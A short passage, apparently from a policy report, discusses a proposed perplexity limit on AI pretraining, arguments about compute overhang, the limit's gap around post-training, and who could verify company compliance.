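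Larsen and colleagues would also like to restrict pretraining research, but they support the perplexity limit even without that restriction. They argue that an overhang does more harm than good only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained, and that companies might lift the limit gradually or not at all. The limit does not cover post-training, which they see as a reason to add further limits later, unless the first agreement makes people less willing to negotiate the others.

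They also want a reasonable third party to judge compliance, but Pachocki's post does not specify one. The Rupture Brief found no outside verifier in Altman and Brockman's essay either, while Kaplan's post discusses evaluators who work inside the companies. Such evaluators could check the loss and also see how a company's spending on reinforcement learning changed after the limit took effect. That change would be the most direct evidence of whether the company was compensating for the limit.
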